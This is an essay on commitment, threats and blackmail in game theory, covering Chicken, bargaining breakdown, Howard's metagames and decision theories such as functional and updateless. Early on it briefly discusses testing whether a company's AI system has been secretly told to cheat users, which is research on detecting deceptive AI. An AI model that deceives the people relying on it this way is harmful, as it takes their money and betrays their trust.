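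Random choices help here too. Suppose looking lowers the follower's payoff by 0.1 in Bagwell's game. In one equilibrium, the leader plays S nine times in ten, and the follower looks half the time and otherwise plays S without looking. Looking is worth the 0.1 to the follower because the leader sometimes plays C. The leader gets 5 on average, the same as if the follower always looked without penalty.

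Kovařík and colleagues give a more concrete example. Alice can entrust $100,000 to a company's AI system. If the system is honest, it makes a profit of $50,000, which she and the company share equally, but the company might have instructed it to take all $150,000. For $7,000 she can hire a programmer to run the system in a test and see what it will do. In one equilibrium she leaves her money in her bank account, where it earns no interest, because she expects the company to cheat. In another, she tests the system five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly, and the company cheats 7% of the time. If the test cost somewhat more, Alice would test just as often, and the company would cheat just enough more to make the test worth its price.

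### What players did in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's result on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. The game had the same structure as his example, with payoffs in German marks. If both players chose S, the leader got 4.80 and the follower got 2.40. If both chose C, the leader got 3.20 and the follower got 4.80. A leader who chose S when the follower chose C got 1.60, and a leader who chose C when the follower chose S got 6.40.

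In each of three sessions, 20 leaders and 20 followers played five rounds, always with a new partner. In one session the followers saw the leader's choice. In the other two, the leader wrote the choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside before they sealed the envelope. This signal was wrong for one chip in one session and for ten in the other. The follower chose before opening the envelope. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders chose S.

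| Chance of a false signal | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

With 10% noise, most leaders began with C, as Bagwell's argument predicts, but moved away from it as they gained experience. Huck and Müller then ran another session with 11 pairs, ten rounds and the same 10% noise. Only three leaders chose S in the first round, but nine did in each of the last three rounds. S was more common overall in the session with 1% noise than in the session with none. Huck and Müller attributed this to boredom among students in the noiseless game, who understood it after two rounds but had to keep playing.

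The followers' behaviour explains the trend. In Bagwell's equilibrium, followers ignore the signal and always choose C, but across the noisy sessions they chose C after only 16 of the 212 signals that indicated S (7.5%). The rate was 10.4% among followers who saw the leader's choice with certainty. Followers in the noisy sessions mostly treated the signal as the leader's actual choice, and leaders learned that S earned them more. In the five-round session with 10% noise, the reported outcomes imply that leaders averaged about 4.55 marks from S and 3.79 from C.

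This is good evidence that experienced players keep the advantage of leading despite a little noise. It is weaker evidence that they play the equilibrium favoured by van Damme and Hurkens. The leaders' final choices are compatible with that equilibrium, but it also makes a precise prediction about followers who receive a "c", and few did once most leaders had settled on S. Students who simply believed what was written on the envelope would have produced much the same results. The students also had only two acts to choose from, and Huck and Müller suspect that with more options, play might settle somewhere between the two predictions.

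### Two commitments at once

So far only one player has been able to commit. Now suppose each driver in Chicken has a lever that locks the steering straight ahead. They decide simultaneously whether to pull it, and then a light on each car's roof shows who did. If only one driver has pulled the lever, the other swerves. If neither has, they play the ordinary game, which is worth −0.1 to each.

Let b be the probability that the other driver pulls the lever. Pulling it gives a driver 1 if the other doesn't and −10 if the other does, for an average of 1 − 11b. Leaving it alone gives −1 if the other pulls and −0.1 otherwise, for an average of −0.1 − 0.9b. The two averages are equal when b = 1.1/10.1, about 0.109. If both drivers pull with this probability, neither can gain by changing, and each gets about −0.198 on average.

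The levers have made both drivers worse off. In every outcome except a crash, the drivers' payoffs add up to zero, so over many games each driver's average payoff is −10 times the probability of a crash. That probability has risen from 1% to about 2%. Most crashes now happen because both drivers locked their steering (about 1.2% of games), and the rest happen when neither did and both went straight anyway.

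In other equilibria, one particular driver always pulls the lever and the other never does. The first gets 1 and the second −1, as before, but identical drivers have no way of knowing which of them is supposed to pull it. Without the lights to show each driver whether the other had pulled the lever, pulling it would be no different from deciding to go straight, and the drivers would go back to crashing one time in a hundred. The additional crashes happen because a driver gains by being seen to be committed when the other isn't.

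Giving the drivers more chances to pull the lever makes this worse. Suppose they get another chance whenever neither has pulled it, up to a fixed number. If continuing is worth v to each driver, the same calculation gives b = (1 − v)/(10 − v), and one can work backwards from the ordinary game.

| Chances to pull the lever | Probability of pulling it at the first chance | Each driver's average payoff | Crashes |
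|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.10 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 10.9% | −0.20 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 11.7% | −0.29 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 16.4% | −0.80 | 8.0% |

As the number of chances grows, the payoff approaches −1, which is what a driver gets by swerving for an opponent who is already committed. Competing to become the leader then leaves both drivers, on average, as badly off as a follower.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian et al., 2025) traces the general form of such games to Renou (2009). In Renou's commitment games, each player first restricts itself to some of its possible actions, and then all the players choose from the actions they have left. These restrictions can make everyone better off when they rule out threats that prevented cooperation. In Chicken, by contrast, the lever rules out swerving, the only action that prevents a crash.

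### Why bargaining breaks down

The same problem arises when two people divide $10. Each could get $9 by being the first to commit visibly to accepting nothing less, but if both commit, they get nothing. Suppose they try at the same time. If only one is committed, the other accepts the remaining $1. If neither is, they take $5 each.

When commitments always work, there is an equilibrium in which each player tries to commit with probability 0.8. Both are then committed in 64% of cases, and each gets $1.80 on average instead of the $5 they could have had if neither had tried to commit.

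Real attempts to commit can fail, for instance because a lawyer turns out to have discretion. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability one half, independently of the other, and a player whose attempt fails is free to give way. If the other player tries to commit, a player who doesn't try gets $3 on average, because she gets $1 half the time and $5 the other half. If she tries too, she gets $9, $5, $1 or nothing with equal probability, which averages $3.75. If the other player doesn't try, she averages $7 by trying and gets $5 by not trying. Both should therefore try, whatever they expect of each other, and in a quarter of their negotiations both get nothing.

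Vincent Crawford gave the classic model of this kind of failure in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). His negotiators choose their demands before they know how much they would lose by backing down. Each then learns their own loss but not the other's. If their demands are incompatible and both would lose too much by backing down, they reach no agreement, even though both would have preferred one at the start.

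Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen developed the idea in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008), where commitments cost a little to make and succeed with probability q. If q is less than 1, only one outcome survives when players repeatedly discard strategies that are certain to do worse than others. Negotiations then break down with probability q², the chance that both sides' commitments succeed, so more reliable commitments lead to more breakdowns. If commitments never fail, three outcomes survive. In two of them, one side or the other takes everything, and the third has a high probability of conflict. In their later work, commitments wear off at random times, and the negotiators hold out until one side's commitment lapses.

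In all these models, the players understand the game perfectly and still waste part of what they could have shared, because each attempt to commit is a reasonable gamble that the other side is still free to yield.

### Making commitments wait

One way to avoid these collisions is to let commitments take effect only after the other side has seen them. Zhu and colleagues study agents that announce proposed actions and then decide whether to be bound by them. The proposals bind only if everyone agrees to the joint plan. Otherwise, each agent chooses freely. Two drivers who had both proposed to go straight would see that the plan ended in a crash and could refuse it. But a driver could no longer force the other to swerve by committing alone.

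*Boomerang*, a proposal posted online, keeps one-sided commitments but adds a compulsory delay before they bind. When the delay ends, a player confirms or withdraws the commitment, and can base that choice on what others have already decided. In Chicken, the rules are meant to push whoever committed later to swerve. If A pulls her lever a second before B pulls his, B would then have time to withdraw. *Boomerang* acknowledges that the delay would create new races, which need further rules, and that whoever provides the means of commitment would have to be persuaded to adopt the rules. A driver with some other way of locking the steering could avoid the delay.

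## The regress of commitments to ignore commitments

A compulsory delay gives both drivers time to see each other's commitments before confirming their own. That helps only if they respond to what they see. Driver B might resolve in advance to confirm his commitment even if A has already made hers, and A might resolve in advance to disregard any driver who has done that. Each side can keep adding commitments about how to treat the other's commitments, with no obvious end.

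### The mayor and the crime boss

An example posted online shows how the series starts. A local crime boss knows a newly elected mayor's many secrets. The mayor's payoff comes first.

| | Mayor gives in | Mayor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Boss blackmails her** | −10, 20 | −100, −1 |
| **Boss leaves her alone** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Blackmail here means demanding money and publishing the secrets if she refuses, so the table already assumes that he carries out his threat. He loses 1 by carrying it out, whereas the Baron stood to lose 100. If nobody makes any further commitment, she gives in, because −10 is better than −100. He foresees this, so he blackmails her and gets 20.

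The mayor therefore has a hypnotist make her incapable of giving in to blackmail, and she livestreams the session. In this world, nobody can break a hypnotic suggestion. The boss would now get −1 by blackmailing her and 0 by leaving her alone, so he doesn't blackmail her.

This works so well that every new mayor does it. At the next election, the boss knows that the likely winner plans to see the hypnotist on her first day in office. On election night he sends her a video of his own session, in which the hypnotist hypnotizes him to blackmail the new mayor even if she has had the treatment. Keeping her appointment would now raise her loss from 10 to 100, so she cancels it and pays.

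A later candidate can answer this during her campaign by having the hypnotist make her refuse even a boss who has bound himself to blackmail mayors like her. If the boss sees this before he records a video, recording it would only leave him with a payoff of −1. But he might have bound himself still earlier to blackmail even such a mayor, and so on.

| Step | Who commits | The commitment | What it refers to | Mayor, boss if the series stops here |
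|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nobody | – | – | −10, 20 |
| 1 | mayor | refuse all blackmail | his demand | 0, 0 |
| 2 | boss | blackmail her even if she makes commitment 1 | her commitment to refuse | −10, 20 |
| 3 | mayor | refuse even if he makes commitment 2 | his commitment to disregard hers | 0, 0 |
| 4 | boss | blackmail her even if she makes commitment 3 | her commitment to disregard his | −10, 20 |

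Whoever makes the highest commitment in the table wins, as long as the other player sees it while still free to respond. Each higher step therefore has to happen before the step it answers. The boss's video has to reach the mayor before her first day in office, and the candidate has to see the hypnotist before the boss records the video.

Once the mayor is bound to refuse all blackmail, commitment 3 adds nothing, since she will already refuse a boss who has made a video. It matters if she sees the video before her appointment. If she has only planned to make commitment 1, she cancels the appointment, but if she has already made commitment 3, she refuses him anyway. The higher steps therefore concern how a player decides which commitments to make.

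One reply to *The Blackmail Equation* reaches a similar series by adding exceptions. A Countess who refuses everybody does badly against a blackmailer who would go ahead regardless, because she gets −100 instead of −10. She might therefore pay such blackmailers and refuse only those whom a firm refusal would have deterred. But then a Baron who could have been deterred has a reason to make himself undeterrable, so she needs an exception to her exception for blackmailers who changed themselves to exploit it. The reply ends with a Countess who pays only irrational blackmailers whom nobody deliberately made that way, and who continues this reasoning up to the highest level she can model. She would need to know a lot about the Baron's past, because she can learn from a bond at the notary what he will do, but not whether he would have left it there had she been less accommodating.

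### Arms races and warnings

The same idea came up in an online discussion of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*. One participant asked why the United States didn't announce, at the end of the Second World War, that it would use nuclear weapons against any country that tried to develop them. Others then argued about a country H, which has nuclear weapons, and a country D, which is developing them. D could commit to continuing no matter what H threatens. One participant asked whether it would still make sense for H to make its threat, whether H could commit to ignoring D's commitment, or whether D should have anticipated the threat and backed down before H made it. He doubted that "first" meant much when both sides had plenty of time to model each other's strategies before acting.

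Another participant thought the answer depended on what H wanted. If H would rather bomb D than let it have nuclear weapons, H is giving what Parfit calls a warning, and D gains nothing from its commitment because H will bomb it anyway. If H would rather let D have them, H is making what Parfit calls a threat, which isn't credible in the first place.

The regress arises only if the crime boss would lose by carrying out his threat. Suppose a newspaper offers him enough for the mayor's secrets that he gets 1 instead of −1 if she refuses and he publishes them. He then does better by blackmailing a mayor who is certain to refuse than by leaving her alone, so commitment 1 no longer protects her and he doesn't need commitment 2. With the original payoffs, each player's commitment requires them to act against their own interest if the other doesn't give way, which is why each can hope that the other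 will.

(Parfit allowed for this kind of escalation too, remarking that a threatener could have threatened to ignore a change in his victim's disposition.)

Another reader of *The Blackmail Equation* foresaw a "precommitment arms race". The Countess could commit to refuse the Baron and to reveal the affair herself as soon as he blackmails her. After a plain refusal, he could keep quiet and lose nothing, but with this commitment he would lose 100 by making any demand. He could respond by committing to blackmail her no matter what, and the reader expected the race to continue until one side gave way or both had made each other miserable. The Countess started by ignoring threats, but she is now making one, since revealing the affair would hurt her too.

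### Howard's metagames

The game theorist Nigel Howard had already studied strategies of this kind in the 1960s, and he set out the theory in *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971). In what he called a metagame, one player chooses a rule that gives a response to every strategy the other player might choose, instead of a single act. At the next level, the other player chooses a rule that gives a response to each of those rules. Neither player needs to know what the other has actually chosen, just as a player with an ordinary strategy doesn't need to know the other's future moves. Howard examined which combinations of these strategies are in equilibrium.

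In Chicken, suppose driver B chooses a rule for responding to what driver A does. A has two possible acts and B has two possible responses to each, so B has four rules to choose from.

| | B always swerves | B always goes straight | B copies A | B does the opposite of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 | −10, −10 | 1, −1 |

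This table has three Nash equilibria. In one, A swerves and B always goes straight. In the other two, A goes straight and B either always swerves or does the opposite of A. In all three, one driver swerves and the other doesn't, as in ordinary Chicken. If B copies A, A's best response is to swerve, but then B would do better by going straight.

At the second level, A chooses a policy that assigns an act to each of B's four rules. There are 16 such policies. One of them is to swerve if B's rule is to copy A, and to go straight otherwise.

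| B's rule | A's act under this policy | B's act | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | straight | swerve | 1, −1 |
| Always go straight | straight | straight | −10, −10 |
| Copy A | swerve | swerve | 0, 0 |
| Do the opposite of A | straight | swerve | 1, −1 |

B now does best by copying A, and A can't do better than swerve against that rule, so both drivers swerving is now an equilibrium. Howard used the same construction to explain how players could cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. The Archduke's commitment was also at this level, because it depended on which of four rules the Baron had adopted.

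But A's policy contains a threat to crash into a driver who always goes straight. The threat can be part of a Nash equilibrium because B never tests it. The old outcomes are also still equilibria. If A's policy is to go straight whatever rule B adopts, B can do no better than swerve. If B always goes straight and A's policy is to swerve for such a driver, neither gains by changing.

Higher levels make the game much larger. B has 65,536 strategies at the third level, and A's number of strategies at the fourth is almost 20,000 digits long. But leaving aside random choices, the equilibrium outcomes from the second level onwards are always the same three: A wins, B wins, or both swerve, so adding levels doesn't help to choose between them. Every equilibrium survives at the next level because a player whose strategies have become functions can always choose one that gives the same response to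 everything. A crash is never an equilibrium because either driver could switch to a policy of always swerving and lose at most 1.

### No highest level

The mayor might hope to end the series by committing to ignore the boss's commitments at every level. Whether she can depends on what a highest level would have to contain.

Suppose a player wants a set of strategies that includes, for every possible way of responding to the strategies in the set, a strategy that responds in that way. No such set exists if there are at least two possible responses to each strategy. Even with only two, there are four ways to respond to a set of two strategies, and 2ⁿ ways to respond to a set of any finite size n, which is always more than n.

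Allowing infinitely many policies doesn't help. If each policy for Chicken says whether to swerve or go straight against every policy on an endless numbered list, the list can't contain every possible policy. It leaves out the policy that, against each policy on the list, does the opposite of what that policy does against itself. This policy differs from policy 1 in how it plays against policy 1, from policy 2 in how it plays against policy 2, and so on. A reply to *The Blackmail Equation* uses the same counting argument to conclude that a player can't, in general, improve its response to each possible opponent separately.

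The argument rules out a level from which a player could respond in any way it liked to every possible opponent. The mayor can still adopt a single rule that covers every level, such as "refuse, whatever he has committed to". This rule is short, and it gives the same answer to all of the infinitely many opponents she might face. But the boss can also adopt "blackmail her, whatever she has committed to". If both do, they get −100 and −1, and neither rule is at a higher level than the other.

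Reasoning through more levels doesn't make a player win either. People who discuss these problems sometimes imagine an opponent that is just a rock with a word written on it. Suppose the mayor faces a similar opponent, a machine that always sends the demand and always publishes the secrets if she doesn't pay. Even if she can model it perfectly, she learns only that nothing she does will change this policy. If she then chooses her best response, she pays. The machine gets the outcome the boss wanted without modelling her at all.

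### What the clock settles

If the players commit publicly, one after another, the order of their commitments does end the regress. Once the boss has seen that the mayor is irrevocably bound to refuse, committing to ignore her commitment gets him −1. Even if he announces that he ignores all such commitments, he is still choosing between −1 and 0. The same is true of the mayor if she sees his video before her appointment, so the argument for making the first visible commitment still applies.

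This gives both the mayor and the boss a reason to commit earlier. The mayor would see the hypnotist during her campaign instead of on her first day in office, and an ambitious student could do so years before running for office. The boss could bind himself to blackmail all future mayors before he knows their names. One reader suggested that anyone who might become mayor should commit never to open a video from the boss. Like the blindfold, this commitment works only if the boss knows about it before he records the video.

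Timing doesn't settle who wins if both players see the hypnotist on the same evening and only find out about each other afterwards. Their commitments then collide, and they get −100 and −1. Timing also doesn't settle it if the players predict commitments instead of waiting to see them. The boss already does this, since he records his video because he expects the mayor to keep a future appointment. If she can predict him equally well, she can take his video into account before he makes it, and he can take that into account too. All of this may happen before either of them has taken any action that could be dated.

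Two readers arguing in the comments on *The Blackmail Equation* eventually agreed on part of this. Timing matters for a specific commitment, such as refusing to be blackmailed by Baron Chastity, which the Countess can make only once she has foreseen the situation. But it doesn't matter when she adopts a general strategy that covers every situation, as long as she does so before the players learn about each other.

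### Threat and refusal compared

One reader of the mayor's story argued that a commitment to blackmail and a commitment to refuse are logically symmetrical. He replaced the two people with two programs that each output 1 or 0. For the boss's program, 1 means blackmail and 0 means leaving the mayor alone. For the mayor's, 1 means giving in and 0 means refusing. A boss bound to blackmail is then a program that always outputs 1, and a mayor bound to refuse is a program that always outputs 0. The digits' meanings are arbitrary, so any proof that used only the form of the programs to show that committed mayors are safe from blackmail would also show, with the labels exchanged, that committed blackmailers always succeed.

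This is right about the logic, but the payoffs are not symmetrical. When threat and refusal collide, the boss gets −1 instead of the 0 he would get by leaving her alone, and the mayor gets −100 instead of the −10 she would get by paying, so she loses 90 times as much as he does. His loss of 1 is the only reason her refusal can deter him, and it is a weak deterrent. Blackmail gives him a positive payoff on average if she gives in more than one time in 21, whereas the Baron needed the Countess to pay more than ten times in 11. The mayor therefore has to be almost perfectly convincing.

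In Chicken, a driver committed to going straight is in the same position as the other driver, both logically and in payoffs, and each does 9 worse in a collision than by swerving. The Baron and the Countess are less symmetric than the two drivers but more symmetric than the mayor and the boss. The scandal would leave the Baron and the Countess each 100 worse off, so, as a reader of *The Blackmail Equation* pointed out, once she has paid she can blackmail him to get the money back. He can then blackmail her again, and this could go on forever. The mayor, by contrast, has nothing to blackmail the boss with.

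The reader who proposed the two programs wondered what very advanced reasoners would do once they recognised the symmetry. He guessed, without much confidence, that they might compromise, with the boss blackmailing the mayor half the time and the mayor always giving in. The mayor would then get −5 on average and the boss 10. The reader disliked this conclusion. It doesn't follow from the symmetry of the programs, because the players' payoffs differ, and the compromise would also reward the boss for being willing to make threats.

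In a reply to *The Blackmail Equation*, Yudkowsky instead favoured responding to offers but not to threats. Someone replied that nobody yet had a decision algorithm that reliably did this. The rule at least gives the mayor a reason to treat threat and refusal differently. She gets 0 if the boss leaves her alone. His threat is meant to leave her with less, whereas an offer would give her the chance of more. Chicken has no such baseline, because both drivers are already on the road and each can describe the other as the one making the threat.

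### Two programs that never finish

The regress can also occur between computer programs. Suppose the boss and the mayor each leave the decision to a program that can run the other's program.

**The boss's program**

1. Run the mayor's program to find out what she does if he blackmails her.
2. If she gives in, blackmail her. Otherwise, leave her alone.

**The mayor's program**

1. Run the boss's program to find out what he does if she refuses.
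2. If he leaves her alone, refuse. Otherwise, give in.

Neither program ever makes a choice, because the boss's program begins by running the mayor's, which begins by running the boss's again, and so on forever. This happens even though it seems sensible for each program to check how the other side would respond before choosing.

The programs in *The Blackmail Equation* avoid this regress when they face each other, because the Countess's program takes the Baron's rule as fixed and never tests how he would respond to her. Armstrong noted that endless loops are a fault of certain naive algorithms, and other programs can reason about each other and still halt.

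A loop can favor one player. One reader remarked that if the Baron gets stuck in a loop, that isn't really the Countess's problem. Similarly, if the boss's program never produces an answer, he never sends a demand, and the mayor gets the payoff of 0 she wanted. But if he had already arranged for a newspaper to receive her secrets at midnight unless she paid, her program's failure to answer would count as a refusal, and she would lose 100.

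In practice, people would stop the calculation at some point and guess the rest. Suppose the boss's program stops after a thousand rounds and assumes that the innermost mayor gives in. The boss one level up therefore blackmails her, the mayor above him gives in, and so on up to the real boss, who decides to blackmail. If the program assumes instead that the innermost mayor refuses, the boss above her leaves her alone, the next mayor refuses, and the real boss leaves the real mayor alone. The real boss's choice therefore depends on the guess about the innermost mayor. If each program uses the guess that suits its owner, the boss expects the mayor to give in and the mayor expects him to leave her alone. He blackmails her, she refuses, and they get −100 and −1.

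The regress shows that being able to commit doesn't guarantee victory, because the other player can commit to ignoring that commitment. Commitments can still be useful, and collisions can still be avoided. A boss who sees that the mayor is bound still does better to leave her alone, and in Howard's metagames a crash is never an equilibrium. But the regress gives neither player a reason to be the one who gives way. The mayor still has to decide how to treat a boss who has bound himself in advance, perhaps only because he expected her to pay.

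## Acausal reasoning: choosing the policy that others predict

If the boss records his video only because he expects the mayor to pay, the video exists partly because of how she makes decisions. Under causal decision theory, she disregards this because her choice can't change whether he recorded the video she is already watching. She therefore compares −10 with −100 and pays. Other decision theories treat the boss's prediction as dependent on her choice.

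### What depends on a decision

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A woman can take only a closed box, or take both that box and a glass box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he expected her to take only that box, or left it empty if he expected her to take both.

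Under causal decision theory, the woman takes both boxes. If the closed box is full with probability p, taking it alone gives her $1,000,000 × p on average. Taking both gives her $1,000 more, whatever p is.

Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. On this view, the woman should take only one box. If she does, the predictor very probably foresaw it, so she can expect $990,000 on average. If she takes both, she has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, or $11,000 on average.

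Functional decision theory gives the same answer for a different reason. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. The predictor has an accurate model of the woman's reasoning, so if her reasoning led her to take both boxes, the model would very probably have produced the same choice, and the closed box would be empty. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the woman and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe adding the same numbers. Neither affects the other, but if both work, it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other's stays the same.

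Evidential and functional decision theory disagree about correlations that don't come from a shared procedure. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He then sends her a letter if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 after reading the letter, or she has termites and won't pay. The letter explains all this. An evidential decision theorist pays, because paying after getting the letter proves that the house has no termites. Under causal and functional decision theory, she should refuse, because her decision doesn't affect whether there are termites. If her policy is to pay, she gets the letter only when she has no termites, and she loses $1,000 each time.

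Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is the view that one should follow the policy that looked best before one observed anything. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are glass, and the predictor puts in the million if she expects the woman to see it and leave the $1,000 behind. The woman sees the million. She should now take everything under both causal and evidential decision theory, since she already knows what the boxes contain. But before she looked, a policy of leaving the $1,000 was worth about $990,000 to her, and a policy of taking everything was worth about $11,000. Under updateless decision theory, she should therefore leave the $1,000 even after seeing the million.

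*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) sorts these theories by whether the agent chooses an act or a policy and by what it supposes would change with that choice. Five of the six combinations matter here.

| Theory | What the agent chooses | What it supposes would change | Closed box | Glass box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | an act, given what it has seen | the act's effects | take both | take both |
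| Evidential | an act, given what it has seen | whatever the act is evidence about | take one | take both |
| Updateless causal | a policy | the policy's effects | take one | take one |
| Updateless evidential | a policy | whatever the policy is evidence about | take one | take one |
| Functional | a policy | whatever depends on the policy, causally or logically | take one | take one |

A victim who has already received a threat is in much the same position as the woman with the glass boxes, because both can see what the predictor did. All three theories that choose a policy take one glass box. Choosing a policy without regard to what one has since observed therefore matters most for blackmail, and even a causal theory can do that.

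### The Countess's policy

We can now state the argument that a victim of this kind has little to fear from threats.

1. The threatener makes a threat only if it predicts that the victim will give in.
2. Its prediction depends on what the victim's decision procedure would do after a threat.
3. If the procedure leads to refusal, the threatener therefore predicts refusal.
4. It therefore makes no threat.

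The argument concerns a responsive threatener, one whose threats depend on how it expects the victim to react. Let p be the victim's policy, B(p) the threatener's best response to it, and U(p, B(p)) the victim's resulting payoff. The victim should choose the p that maximizes U(p, B(p)).

| The Countess's policy p | The Baron's best response B(p) | Her payoff U(p, B(p)) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if he threatens | threaten her, for a payoff of 10 | −10 |
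| Refuse if he threatens | leave her alone, for 0 instead of −100 | 0 |

She does better with the policy of refusing. A Countess who follows causal decision theory waits for the Baron's demand, treats it as fixed, and compares −10 for paying with −100 for refusing. Both calculations use the same payoffs, but only the comparison of policies lets the Baron's behaviour vary with her choice.

This is the formula for a leader's value, u(x, b(x)), with the Countess as the leader. She leads because the Baron can predict her, even though she never bound herself beforehand. He only needs to know what she would do if she got his letter, and the answer is the same whether she decided years ago or will decide on the day.

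A reader of *The Blackmail Equation* called this "free precommitment". The reader argued that an agent should simply do whatever it wishes it had bound itself to do. Yudkowsky and Soares add that ordinary precommitments take foresight and often money, and an agent can't arrange one for every situation it might meet.

The Countess also no longer gains by returning the Baron's letters unopened. A driver in Chicken can benefit from a blindfold because he would swerve if he saw that the other driver was committed. If his policy is to go straight even if she is committed, and she knows this, seeing her does him no harm. Yudkowsky and Soares count this in favour of their theory, since economists usually assume that a rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something.

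### Who treats whose choice as fixed

In *The Blackmail Equation*, the Baron wins with the same payoffs because the Countess responds to his rule, rather than he to hers. His superior epistemic vantage, as Yudkowsky called it, depends on her treating that rule as fixed. If she does, he has no reason to ask what would happen if her policy were different. Armstrong points out that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage, because the person facing the boxes can't adopt a rule for responding to the predictor's rule.

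In a footnote, Armstrong calls his own argument "a lie" because the true version would be tedious and tricky to spell out. The Countess can consider what would happen if the Baron decided differently, and she may have a dozen options besides paying and refusing. The Baron keeps his advantage as long as they both know that these thoughts and options will never affect what she does.

Readers objected that nothing forces a Countess to be like this. One said the model shows only that a Countess "designed a particular way" can be blackmailed. Another thought "epistemic" was the wrong word, because if both players know each other's source code, the Baron wins because the Countess's decision algorithm is defective, not because he knows more.

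Armstrong agreed that he had described the conditions under which blackmail works. But he argued that a Countess in the weaker position can't get out of it, because if she could stop treating the Baron's choice as fixed, she was never really treating it as fixed. This is true of a Countess whose algorithm already treats his choice as fixed, but it gives nobody a reason to adopt that algorithm. Someone who is still deciding how to respond to threats hasn't yet settled which kind of Countess she is. Her formula is correct if the Baron responds to her policy, and his is correct if she responds to his rule. The two formulas can't both be correct, which becomes a problem when two agents both reason this way.

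### Poor predictions and unresponsive threateners

Suppose the Baron predicts the Countess's policy correctly with probability a. He threatens her only if he predicts that she will pay, and his bond makes him talk if she then refuses. If her policy is to pay, she gets −10a on average. If her policy is to refuse, she gets −100(1 − a), because she suffers only when he wrongly predicts that she will pay. Refusing is better if a is greater than 10/11, or about 91%. If he is right 99% of the time, she gets −1 by refusing and −9.9 by paying. If he is right 90% of the time, she gets −10 by refusing and −9 by paying.

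Newcomb's problem works with a much less accurate predictor. With $1,000 and $1,000,000 in the boxes, taking one box is better as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests learning programs on a version with $1 and $10, where the threshold is 55%. The Countess needs a better predictor because she loses 100 from each mistake and saves only 10 from each correct prediction. In general, if the demand is c and the threatened loss is L, refusing is the better policy when the predictor is right more often than L/(L + c), so a smaller demand requires a more accurate predictor.

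An unresponsive opponent makes its threat whatever the victim's policy is, and carries it out if she doesn't pay. Against such an opponent, B(p) is the same for every policy, so under the formula the Countess should pay. The theory therefore recommends refusing a threat only when the calculation favors refusal. For example, the mayor should pay a boss who has a newspaper waiting to buy her secrets, if he will leave her alone afterwards.

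Usually a victim doesn't know which kind of opponent she will meet. Suppose the Baron is unresponsive with probability w and otherwise predicts her perfectly. If her policy is to pay, she always loses 10. If her policy is to refuse, she loses 100 with probability w, so refusing is better if w is below 0.1.

If the Countess's policy is to refuse and the responsive Barons never make mistakes, every threat she receives comes from an unresponsive Baron. When she opens the letter, she knows that she will lose 100 by refusing and that nothing would have deterred this Baron. Her policy is still to refuse, because a Countess who paid at this point would also get letters from all the responsive Barons.

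Even if the mayor could recognise the unresponsive Barons, an exception for them would give the others a reason to bind themselves, as in the regress. But a Baron who binds himself for that reason still counts as responsive for the purposes of her policy, because he did so only after predicting that she would pay. On this argument, the mayor should refuse a boss who recorded his video because he expected her to pay, provided that he predicts well enough, and pay a boss who would have recorded it anyway.

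### Which procedures count as the same

The second step of the argument is that the threatener's prediction depends on the victim's decision procedure. This is clearest if the threatener runs a copy of her program, but a blackmailer is more likely to rely on what he knows about people like her.

Suppose that 99 countesses in 100 pay, and that the Baron's method of judging character is right nine times in ten. Refusers are so rare that even when he predicts a countess will refuse, there is about a 92% chance that she will pay. Blackmail is worthwhile for him if that chance is above 91%, so he threatens every countess, whatever he predicts. A policy of refusing therefore doesn't deter him, and the rare countess who refuses gets −100.

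But if the other countesses reason as she does, one might say that her procedure affects him after all, through them. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) raises this question about a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor sorts people into categories. It isn't clear that functional decision theory applies, because the predictor has no model of the agent's own decision procedure. But the predictor relies on what earlier participants did, and they had decision procedures too. If an agent imagines its own procedure giving a different output, perhaps it should also imagine that many earlier participants had acted differently.

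Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two systems depends on a common function when both compute it. This is easy to apply to calculators but harder to apply to two countesses who reason alike only up to a point. Levinstein and Soares (2020) acknowledge in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full specification of the theory needs an account of how similar two algorithms are. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) instead treats the similarity as a matter of belief. Agents may share parts of their decision procedures because of a common cause. An agent that is uncertain about such causes can learn something about the others from its own policy, even if it is not an exact copy of them.

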